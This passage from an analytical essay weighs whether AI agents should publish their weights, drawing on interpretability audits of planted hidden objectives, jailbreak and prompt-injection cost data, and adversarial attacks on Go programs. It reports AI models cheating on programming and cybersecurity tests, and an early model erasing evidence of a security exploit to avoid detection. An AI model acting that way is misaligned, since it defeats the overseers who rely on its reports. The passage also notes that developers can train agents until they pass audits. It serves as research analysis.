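Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models with planted misbehavior. One had learned to cheat on programming tests. When a user asked it for ordinary code to check credit card numbers, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were among the top words at the start of its answer, while a clean version had words like "code" and "request". The other was the model from Marks and colleagues' game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a clean version.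 The logit lens, an older technique that reads every layer as if it were the last, found neither word.

These results are less useful to a counterparty than they look. The researchers already knew what each model was hiding, and therefore which words to count, and they had a clean version for comparison. Most of the top words in the model from Marks and colleagues' game were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat". A counterparty would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among them and work out why they mattered.

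The lens can also miss an intention. It names only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other. A list with "agent", "cheat" and "partner" would not reveal who was cheating whom. Some lists make no sense to people. Anthropic's *Global workspace*, a summary for general readers, explains that most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the patterns the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehavior could also bypass these patterns if training had reinforced it until it was automatic. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

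Natural language autoencoders give fuller descriptions but sometimes invent things. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these errors by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which a tool's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple classifiers run directly on the activations were still better at identifying the kind of activation.

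To read an intention, a counterparty has to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. Tools that examine a model's internals have not helped with this so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript of a model's behavior and asked whether a given change to the prompt would alter that behavior. The predictor did no better with any of three such tools than with the transcript alone. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools either. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior. But when changing the prompt altered the behavior, the descriptions from one tool, an autoencoder, stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

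Bazzani and Mossing had a similar result. They showed a model 30 questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked, and tried to tell from its activations whether the wrong mark had caused its mistake. Their method stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their refinements helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better tools for reading activations will not help much in learning about intentions. The weights still determine what the model would have done, and the counterparty can find out by changing the prompt and running the model again.

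### Planted objectives and real ones

These audits measured success at finding planted behaviors, and a real intention could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting may make a behavior easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of what the network represents. An intention that emerged gradually from general training might leave no such mark. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that the kinds of internal tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviors did not help with behavior that had arisen on its own. However, their task was also different, because it required predicting the effect of an edit rather than naming a hidden aim.

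Planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting can damage the rest of the model. It examines 80 models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. The original training had lowered the models' scores for general conversation to 85.7% of the undamaged model's, and their scores for natural-looking reasoning to 46.7%.

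When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a gentler method, most of the lost ability returned. Models that recovered more of their general abilities also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. In a separate set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and the lens's success was 0.76. A capable, undamaged agent may therefore be easier to read than a test model, at least with this tool.

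A damaged model may not be a favorable case for an auditing tool. This weakens *Pando*'s argument for taking failures on planted rules seriously, which is that a simple planted rule is a favorable case, so a tool that struggles with it is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, whereas an agent that acquired a bad disposition by accident may reveal it when asked. But a developer that wants to deceive its partners can download the published audit tools and keep training its agent until it passes. AuditBench's hardest models are probably the better guide to that case. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind future agents will resemble.

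### Limits that better tools would not remove

Many of these failures may be temporary. Researchers introduced the J-lens and natural language autoencoders in 2026, and Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoders within months. But some obstacles are mathematical and would affect any future tool.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits, the small groups of neurons that produce a particular behavior. In a typical problem, the searcher has a network M, an input x and a limit u, and must find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, so that C(x) = M(x). Checking every possibility quickly becomes infeasible. A network of 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion groups of ten, and a network of 1,000 contains more than 10²³.

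Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many versions an approximate answer is just as hard to guarantee. They also distinguish between circuits that match the network on known inputs and circuits that match it on all inputs. A circuit that matches on known inputs can look like a complete explanation and still fail on an input that nobody tested, so a counterparty that wants to know an agent's intentions needs one that matches on all inputs.

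These proofs concern the worst case, and they apply to multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks that also form part of modern language models. The networks that developers train may be easier to analyze. Some less demanding searches are feasible, such as finding a circuit that contains at least one essential neuron and possibly some superfluous ones. A counterparty may not need to find a circuit if it can learn enough from the model's behavior.

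Cryptographers have also proved, for some networks and under standard assumptions, that nobody can efficiently find certain hidden behavior even with access to the weights. An honest developer has no reason to build such behavior into its agent, so this limit matters most when the counterparty suspects deliberate deception.

### Large laboratories and small counterparties

An agent's developer can usually interpret it better than anyone else, because the developer has the training records, earlier versions of the model, and the resources to build interpretation tools for it. Bazzani and Mossing give two examples from Anthropic. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how its answer would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos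 Preview had removed the evidence of a security exploit it had devised, and the autoencoder's output described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

A small counterparty may have only the published file and may struggle even to run it. Karvonen and colleagues studied models with up to 397 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest needs about 800 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The counterparty could rent suitable machines by the hour, so the main obstacle to running the model is cost.

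An analysis of activations is harder to buy in this way, because an autoencoder works properly only on the model it was built for. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new one for every modified copy of a model would cost more than the audit. The study therefore applied existing autoencoders to twelve modified models, each with a secret word that its outputs hinted at but never included. The autoencoders' descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. That is probably often enough for an auditor who reads many positions and knows there is a secret word. But an agent's intention may not be expressible in one word, and a counterparty would not know whether there was anything to find.

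Automated auditing narrows the gap in labor and know-how. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and investigator, and Karvonen and colleagues have released their code. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* announces free code and a website where anyone can explore the activations of several open models. A small firm can therefore use methods that took specialists months to develop. It can also pay to use a stronger model as an analyst. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess facts about a text's author, such as their native language. Qwen guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. These were facts about human writers, but a counterparty might similarly learn more about an agent by giving its transcripts to a stronger model than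 by examining the agent's internals.

In the published tests, large laboratories' internal tools have also added little to what good questioning finds, and a small counterparty can question a model almost as well as a laboratory can. The laboratories may have a larger advantage than this suggests, because their findings about their own models are individual cases, and nobody knows how many intentions they missed or how many they would have found without internal tools.

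A counterparty that downloads these tools can partly analyze the weights, but how much it learns depends on the agent. With AuditBench's best tool, the investigator found more than 80% of the behaviors that models had learned from documents. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Without the developer's training records, the counterparty can't easily tell which group its agent resembles, so it may not know how much to trust an audit that finds nothing.

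## Whether finding a weakness is easier than establishing an intention

An attacker searching an agent's weights for a weakness has an easier task than an auditor looking for its intentions, because the attacker needs to find only one. If a message makes the agent sell a $10,000 machine for $6,000, and works again on a second try, the attacker doesn't need to understand anything else about the agent. The argument against publishing weights relies on this difference.

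### One example against all situations

The two claims have different logical forms:

weakness: for at least one input, the agent acts against its own or its principal's interest

good intention: in every relevant situation, the agent pursues what it claims to pursue

A single input can prove that a model has a weakness, but observing its behavior proves an intention only if the observations cover every relevant situation. An agent that deceives its partner in 1% of negotiations has a 13% chance of getting through the two hundred mock negotiations in the earlier example without deceiving anyone, even if they are a fair sample of real ones.

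An attacker can also measure progress. If one attempt gets the price down to $9,500 and another to $9,000, the second is the better one to build on. An auditor has no agreed scale for intentions. An agent that makes a poor offer might be dishonest, mistaken or just bargaining, so the auditor can't tell from the offer whether the search is getting closer to a hidden aim.

### Why proving that no bad input exists is hard

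A simpler version of the auditor's task is to prove that a network never breaks a precisely stated rule. Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this is NP-complete even for simple rules and a common kind of network. As with the NP-hard searches for circuits, no known method is quick in every case, but a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check.

The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any input, each unit is therefore either on or off. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to linear equations that a computer can solve easily, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on-off combinations.

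The "solution" here is an input that breaks the rule, and running the network once on that input proves that it does. Proving that no such input exists may require ruling out an enormous number of combinations, and nobody knows of a short proof that works in every case.

Katz and colleagues' program reduces the work by first solving only the linear part of the problem, leaving aside whether each unit is on or off. The solution often rules out one of the two states for a unit, and the program tries both for the units that remain. It proved several properties of networks designed to run on board aircraft. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), there were 45 of these networks with 300 units each, and the program could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Researchers are still extending it, for example to the convolutional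 networks common in image recognition (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026).

Part of the difficulty is that language models are vastly larger than the aircraft networks. The program also needs a rule written as linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "deals honestly with its partners" in that form.

The proof also applies to attackers, since finding an input that breaks the rule is the same NP-complete problem. Some networks may have weaknesses that nobody could find in a reasonable time. But an attacker who fails to find one kind of weakness can look for another, while a verifier who runs out of time still doesn't know whether the network always follows the rule.

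### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides some of the best evidence of how often attackers succeed in practice. A superhuman Go program seems a difficult target because its opponents can make only legal moves, and because it learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed the easier tricks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

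The researchers' first opponent took 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It lost all 1,000 games after they gave KataGo a simple extra rule. A second opponent took about 14% of KataGo's training computation and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Both opponents lost to amateurs, so they had found weaknesses in KataGo rather than learned to play Go well.

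KataGo's developers added positions from the second attack to its training, and by May 2023 the opponent won none of 50 games against a new version. After further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same version, which was searching much more deeply.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses. One was KataGo's own extra training, which was more extensive by then. In another, a copy of KataGo went through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for attacks and the copy learned to resist them. The table shows how newly trained opponents did against these two defenses. KataGo normally plays at a superhuman level when it examines only about 64 positions per move.

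| Defense | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on known attacks | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, same opponent | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, final opponent of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

Tseng and colleagues' third defense was a program with a different network design. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the earlier opponent.

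The defenses increased the computation needed for an attack but did not prevent attacks. Finding attacks took a lot of computation, 18 times as much over the nine rounds as learning to resist them. A repair protected the program well against the attack that prompted it but poorly against variations that people would find easy to handle.

More recent work on other games has found similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a specially trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against programs produced by every method tested, although programs trained against varied opponents held up better. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), some card-game programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That result comes from one training run per program, but it suggests that ordinary performance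 is a poor guide to how exploitable a program is. Finding weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a fast method of finding them in game-playing programs that needs no training.

### What weights add to ordinary access

Many weaknesses can be found without the weights, so publishing the weights is responsible only for exposing the others. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo without looking at KataGo's weights, although they could run the network on any position. One of them, a Go expert, learned the program's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, where his only access to the bot was playing against it. The program also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs it had not played before. An agent that keeps its weights private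 may therefore already be exposed if it resembles a public model.

Published weights do seem to make attacks easier. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, puts the difference at a factor of about 15 in *State of Jailbreaks*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that published models were broken about as quickly as private ones with weak defenses, so most of the difference comes from private models whose developers had invested heavily in protecting them.

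This comparison probably overstates the risk to an agent that publishes its weights. AISI's concern is that someone will misuse their own copy of a model, for instance by removing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests or by switching off the monitoring around it. If a counterparty did this, the agent it was negotiating with would still have its training and monitoring, and its owner could still repair it.

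Weights help a counterparty exploit somebody else's agent mainly by giving it the same private, unlimited access that helps an auditor. The counterparty can test attacks on its own copy and use only those that worked. Weights also allow more efficient searches than Wang and colleagues could use. Suppose attackers have a 60% chance of finding a costly weakness through an agent's ordinary service and a 75% chance if they have its weights. Only the extra 15 percentage points count toward the exposure loss from publishing.

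An owner can retrain its agent to remove a weakness, but the agent then no longer runs on the published weights. To let counterparties examine the repaired agent, the owner has to publish the new weights, which gives them to attackers too.

### Whether weaknesses are becoming more expensive to find

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. For requests related to biological weapons, which developers guard against especially carefully, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Davies puts the time at 5 hours for such requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

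AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. More capable models were barely harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The developer's spending on defenses seemed to matter more. A later test of GPT-5.5 took six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

The cost of finding a weakness can differ greatly between models available at the same time. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a cost above $14,200 for this method.

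Expertise made a large difference. A thousand randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok, while 500 guided by experts produced 385. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that the two models that resisted did so only against the attacks FAR.AI ran, and they might have failed against a better-informed attacker. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, writes that AISI, given extensive access to the system, found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

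Jailbreaks mostly concern what a model will tell its own user. The closest equivalent for an agent dealing with a counterparty is prompt injection, in which text from someone else contains instructions that turn the agent against its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in one internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, up from 18. This improvement helps considerably against an attacker whom the owner can cut off after ten attempts, but it helps much less against one who can practice on a private copy.

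Attackers' tools are also improving. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The target was a computer network rather than an AI agent, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that it had no human defenders. Still, a defense that takes an expert seven hours to break today may soon take an attacker with a good model much less effort, so rising expert hours alone don't show that attacks are becoming impractical.

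### One example of a bad intention

A single example might be enough to expose a bad intention, just as it can expose a weakness. If an agent writes in its private notes that it plans to take a partner's deposit and disappear, the partner doesn't need to examine how it would act in every other situation. Proving that an agent has no weaknesses is as hard as proving that its intentions are good, because it requires a claim about all inputs. Finding a fault is therefore easier than ruling one out, whether the fault is a weakness or a bad intention. The argument against publishing weights still has force because an attacker wants to find a fault, while a well-disposed agent wants its counterparty to rule one out.

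Examples of bad intentions are also rarely as clear as those private notes. When AISI tested models on cybersecurity tasks, some cheated unprompted. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Yet AISI cautions that the cheating does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Dozens of examples may therefore fail to establish an intention, whereas an attacker who has found a way to get a machine for $6,000 can use that method without knowing why it works.

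A search that finds no examples gives even weaker evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. That is mildly reassuring, but only about this kind of sabotage in this kind of job. OpenAI warned in its account of GPT-6 Astra's tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Part of the reason is that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested.

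The objection does narrow the asymmetry. If auditors could reliably provoke and recognize bad behavior in agents with bad intentions, passing an audit would be strong evidence of good intentions, though not proof. The low success rates on the hardest models in AuditBench show that auditors are far from being able to do this.

### Owners who search first

Before publishing anything, an owner can look for weaknesses with better access and more time than most attackers have. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers and checks that previously found attacks no longer work. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers can also help. AISI tells companies what it finds and they try to fix it, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But a repair can be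 hard to confirm. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

The owner has to find nearly all the weaknesses, while an attacker needs only one that the owner missed. Suppose an agent has N weaknesses, the owner finds and repairs each with probability q, and an attacker finds each remaining one with probability a. If these chances are independent,

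chance that the attacker finds at least one = 1 − (1 − a(1 − q))^N

An attacker with a 30% chance of finding each of an agent's 20 weaknesses is almost certain to succeed if the owner repairs none of them. If the owner repairs each weakness with 90% probability, the attacker still succeeds 46% of the time. At 99%, this falls to 6%. The owner does better if attackers use the same tools and look in the same places, because they are then likely to miss the same weaknesses the owner missed.

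KataGo's history suggests that owners can miss many weaknesses in their own programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Its developers then defended it against the known attacks, and new opponents found others. But the developers were defending against people who could run the program privately for as long as they liked. An owner who publishes an agent's weights creates the same situation.

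### When the asymmetry holds

Attackers have the advantage when they can recognize success and the counterparty cannot list the situations it cares about. If the deal is narrow enough, the counterparty can list them. Suppose an agent's only job is to accept or reject contracts from a fixed menu of 5,000, and its answer depends only on the contract. A counterparty with the weights can try every contract in an afternoon and learn what the agent will do without judging its intentions. For a small network and a rule that can be written as linear constraints, a program like Katz and colleagues' may be able to check whether the network follows the rule across a range of inputs too large to try one by one.

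An attacker also loses much of its advantage if its goal is hard to measure. It can see at once whether an agent has cut its price, but it can't quickly tell whether it has made the agent give slightly worse advice over several years. In the second case, the attacker would face many of the auditor's difficulties.

The weakness must also be worth the cost of finding it. A counterparty with $5,000 at stake has no reason to spend $14,200 on a search, though it might spend $278. But if an owner runs the same weights in a thousand deals, an attacker may be able to exploit one weakness in all of them and spread the cost of the search across every deal it takes part in. The owner's best protection then is to notice the first few losses and replace the agent before the attacker can cause more.

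## When publishing weights pays if few counterparties can read them

A well-disposed agent can have good reason to keep its weights private even from counterparties that could read them perfectly. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example with two countries on the verge of war.

### A country with a weak point

Country 1 offers to split a disputed territory, and country 2 can accept the offer or fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is the weak point in its defenses. Country 1 will not attack either place on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once its inspectors knew the weak point, it would attack.

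The bargaining setup comes from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), and DiGiovanni and Clifton's version adds the weak point. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong army would win 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 then expects 0.6 from war if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. These are the smallest offers it would accept in each case.

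If country 1 considers the two equally likely, it offers 0.2. A weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with 0.5 on average. Offering 0.6 would guarantee peace but leave it only 0.4. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, the low offer is better as long as the chance of facing a strong army is below

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2/3

Suppose a strong country 2 admits the inspectors. Country 1 then offers 0.6, which is what country 2 expected to get by fighting. The inspection prevents a war that would have wasted 0.2, but country 1 keeps the whole saving. If country 2 would lose even 0.01 from an attack on its weak point, it would rather fight than admit the inspectors. This is an extreme case, because country 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the two countries split the saving equally, country 2 would gain 0.1 from the inspection, so it would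 admit the inspectors if it expected to lose less than that at its weak point.

If the inspectors can find the weak point but cannot judge the army's strength, country 1 still offers 0.2 and a strong country 2 still fights, but it has now also revealed its weak point. When the inspectors could judge strength, the inspection produced a saving, so a binding promise to share it and not to attack could have made inspection worthwhile. Here there is no saving to share, and a promise not to attack would only leave country 2 as well off as if it had refused inspection.

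An agent that publishes its weights to receivers who are poor at analyzing them is in this second position. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand commitments hidden in each other's neural networks unless their developers coordinate.

Governments have refused thorough inspections for fear of exposing weak points. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War, although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. The office that concealed those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so thorough inspections could have helped his enemies overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq could have been protecting Saddam.

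Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not exposed the regime in this way. That is hard to establish, and Iraq did plan to resume the programs once sanctions ended. But the officials clearly gave too little weight to an innocent reason for refusing.

Britain opposed inspections between the world wars because they would have shown how little war material it had. Its refusal was a sign of weakness in exactly what other countries wanted to know about. A counterparty that knows only that an agent refuses to publish its weights can't tell whether the agent is hiding a similar weakness or has another reason to refuse.

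### A model with readers and non-readers

The numbers in the following illustrative model do not come from any study. Agents' trustworthiness, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each counterparty estimates x, and the agent's payoff is the average estimate, minus an exposure loss c if it publishes its weights. An exposure loss of 0.05 is as bad for the agent as a drop of 0.05 in every counterparty's estimate.

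A share r of counterparties can read the weights and learn x. The others respond to a published file exactly as they respond to silence, and give the agent some estimate m in both cases. Agents below a cutoff t stay silent, so readers estimate a silent agent at t/2. The payoffs are

publishing: r·x + (1 − r)·m − c

silence: r·t/2 + (1 − r)·m

The non-readers' estimates cancel out. An agent exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so r·t − c = r·t/2, which gives

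t = 2c/r

When every counterparty is a reader, this is the standard model of costly disclosure, which Bertomeu and colleagues trace to Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. If the cost of publishing, c, is 0.05, only the bottom tenth of agents stay silent. The bottom half stay silent if one counterparty in five is a reader, and nobody publishes if one in ten or fewer are. If all the others are silent, the best agent can raise a reader's estimate from 1/2 to 1 by publishing. Its overall gain is r/2, where r is the share of counterparties who are readers, and this exceeds c only if r is greater than 2c.

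The seller in Fishman and Hagerty's model has a similar problem, because too few customers understand its disclosure to make a higher price worthwhile. But publishing weights also exposes the agent to a loss, so if few counterparties can read them, the agent ends up worse off than if it hadn't published.

Readers can also be naive about silence. Suppose a fraction n of them still estimate a silent agent at 1/2, while the rest correctly estimate t/2. The condition at the cutoff becomes

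t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2 + c/r

Collecting the terms in t gives

t = (2c/r + n) / (1 + n)

Without an exposure loss, this reduces to the earlier cutoff, n/(1 + n). The table gives the share of agents that stay silent when c is 0.05.

| Reader share, r | No naive readers | Half of readers naive | All readers naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
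| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Naivety enlarges the silent group, but publishing still stops at r = 2c in every column. When all agents are silent, the average silent agent is a 1/2, so naive and sophisticated readers make the same estimate. Teaching counterparties to be suspicious of silence therefore has a large effect when most of them can read weights and no effect when hardly any can.

The model also assumes that receivers know how much each agent would lose by publishing. But Bertomeu and colleagues argue that senders usually know this better than outsiders. Their estimates from companies' earnings forecasts suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between companies. An agent's owner also knows more than counterparties about how many weaknesses the agent still has.

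Suppose a fraction h of agents, good and bad alike, are so vulnerable that they never publish, and counterparties know h but not which agents these are. The average silent agent is then

(h/2 + (1 − h)t²/2) / (h + (1 − h)t)

If h is one half and every counterparty is a sophisticated reader, the cutoff for the less vulnerable agents rises from 0.1 to about 0.47. Silent agents average 0.42, so a counterparty that treated one as the worst type would be badly wrong. Mediocre agents also benefit, because counterparties can't distinguish them from the vulnerable ones.

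### Publishing as an act

Non-readers who treat agents that publish the same as agents that stay silent are ignoring useful evidence. When r is 0.2 and nobody is naive, the agents that publish average 0.75 and the silent ones average 0.25. A non-reader who knew this could trust publishers more without opening a file. But once non-readers trust publishers more, badly disposed agents have a reason to publish too.

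Suppose every counterparty assumes that a silent agent is a 0, and every agent publishes. Non-readers see a file from everybody and estimate each agent at 1/2. The worst agent gets an estimate of 0 from readers and 1/2 from non-readers, so its payoff is (1 − r)/2 − c. Silence would bring it 0. It therefore publishes as long as

(1 − r)/2 ≥ c

and every better agent does as well. With c at 0.05, this holds whenever readers make up no more than 90% of counterparties.

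Counterparties who cannot read the weights learn nothing when every agent publishes. They estimate every agent at 1/2, as they would if nobody had published. Each agent publishes because it would stand out if it alone stayed silent. Having few readers encourages publishing here, because fewer counterparties can identify the worst agent from its weights.

If 5% of counterparties can read weights (r = 0.05), either everybody or nobody may publish, depending on what non-readers expect. The average estimate across all agents is 1/2 in both cases, so the average agent is 0.05 worse off when everybody publishes. Readers gain because they learn each agent's type, but the other 95% of counterparties gain nothing.

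A few receptive non-readers are enough to produce this result. Suppose r is 0.2, another 10% of counterparties are non-readers who treat silence as the worst sign, and the remaining 70% ignore whether an agent publishes. The receptive non-readers estimate a publisher at 1/2 and a silent agent at 0, so publishing raises the average estimate of an agent by 0.05. This exactly offsets the worst agent's exposure loss, so it has no reason to stay silent. If trusting "open" agents became fashionable, every agent could therefore end up publishing long before many people can read weights.

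Publishing can be informative even if nobody can read the weights, provided it harms badly disposed agents more. Suppose it harms an agent of type x by 1 − x, perhaps because owners of trustworthy agents also take more care to remove weaknesses. If types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and non-readers interpret publishing correctly, they estimate publishers 1/2 higher than silent agents, whatever the cutoff. Agents above 0.5 gain more from this higher estimate than they lose by publishing, so the top half publish and the non-readers are right to trust them more.

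However, this requires very large losses. In the example, the worst agent would lose as much as the difference between the best and worst reputations. If the losses from publishing were only a tenth as large, every agent would publish and non-readers would again learn nothing.

Bertomeu and colleagues describe another way an unreadable disclosure can carry information, which depends on firms choosing how much to spend on it. In one equilibrium, a firm publicly spends its entire value on an unverified disclosure if that value is less than the cost of verifying its claims. Investors infer the firm's value from the amount, but the firm has nothing left. An agent can't copy this by publishing its weights, because it doesn't choose how much exposure the file creates.

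### The ratio of weakness-finders to readers

The exposure loss depends on how many counterparties can find weaknesses. Let a be the share who can, and k the loss that each of them causes, so that c = a × k. If non-readers ignore the act of publishing and nobody is naive, the cutoff is

t = 2k × (a/r)

For a given k, whether publishing continues depends only on a/r, the ratio of weakness-finders to readers. Publishing stops when this ratio reaches 1/(2k). If k is 0.2, that is 2.5 weakness-finders per reader.

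The table shows what happens when better tools raise a, r or both, with k at 0.2. In the last column, non-readers draw the correct conclusion from whether an agent publishes.

| Weakness-finders, a | Readers, r | Exposure loss, c | Silent share if non-readers ignore publishing | Silent share if they interpret it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
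| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If non-readers ignore publishing, better tools don't lead more agents to publish when they raise, in equal proportion, the share of counterparties who can read the weights and the share a who can find weaknesses in them. They only make publishing more damaging for the agents that already do it. Once every counterparty can find weaknesses, a can't rise further, so better tools can only add readers.

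If non-readers take publishing into account, better tools can also make publishing more informative. In the last row, exposure has become so damaging that the bottom quarter of agents don't publish. Those who do average about 0.63, so even a counterparty that can't read weights has some reason to trust them.

Public tools seem likely to raise both shares. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* proves a related result about an AI that gives the same public advice to a defender and an attacker. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker who is at least as capable can use it to work out his. Audit software that anyone can download is similar to such advice. But the theorem covers only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas a well-disposed agent and its counterparty both gain from trust. The paper also gives examples in which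 revealing only part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker.

Arms control has the same difficulty. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology that makes cheating easier to detect can make an agreement less likely if it also reveals more of a country's vulnerabilities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to monitoring AI training and describes a cycle. A country that fears what analysts will infer from its data provides less of it. This raises doubts about its compliance, so the other side demands more access, which increases the country's fear.

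Some tools improve the ratio. Coe and Vaynman describe how American negotiators in the 1980s devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Such a tool raises r but barely changes a. Researchers have no comparable tool for weights, since a counterparty that can run a model to test its honesty can also run it to practice attacks.

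### What a request for weights reveals

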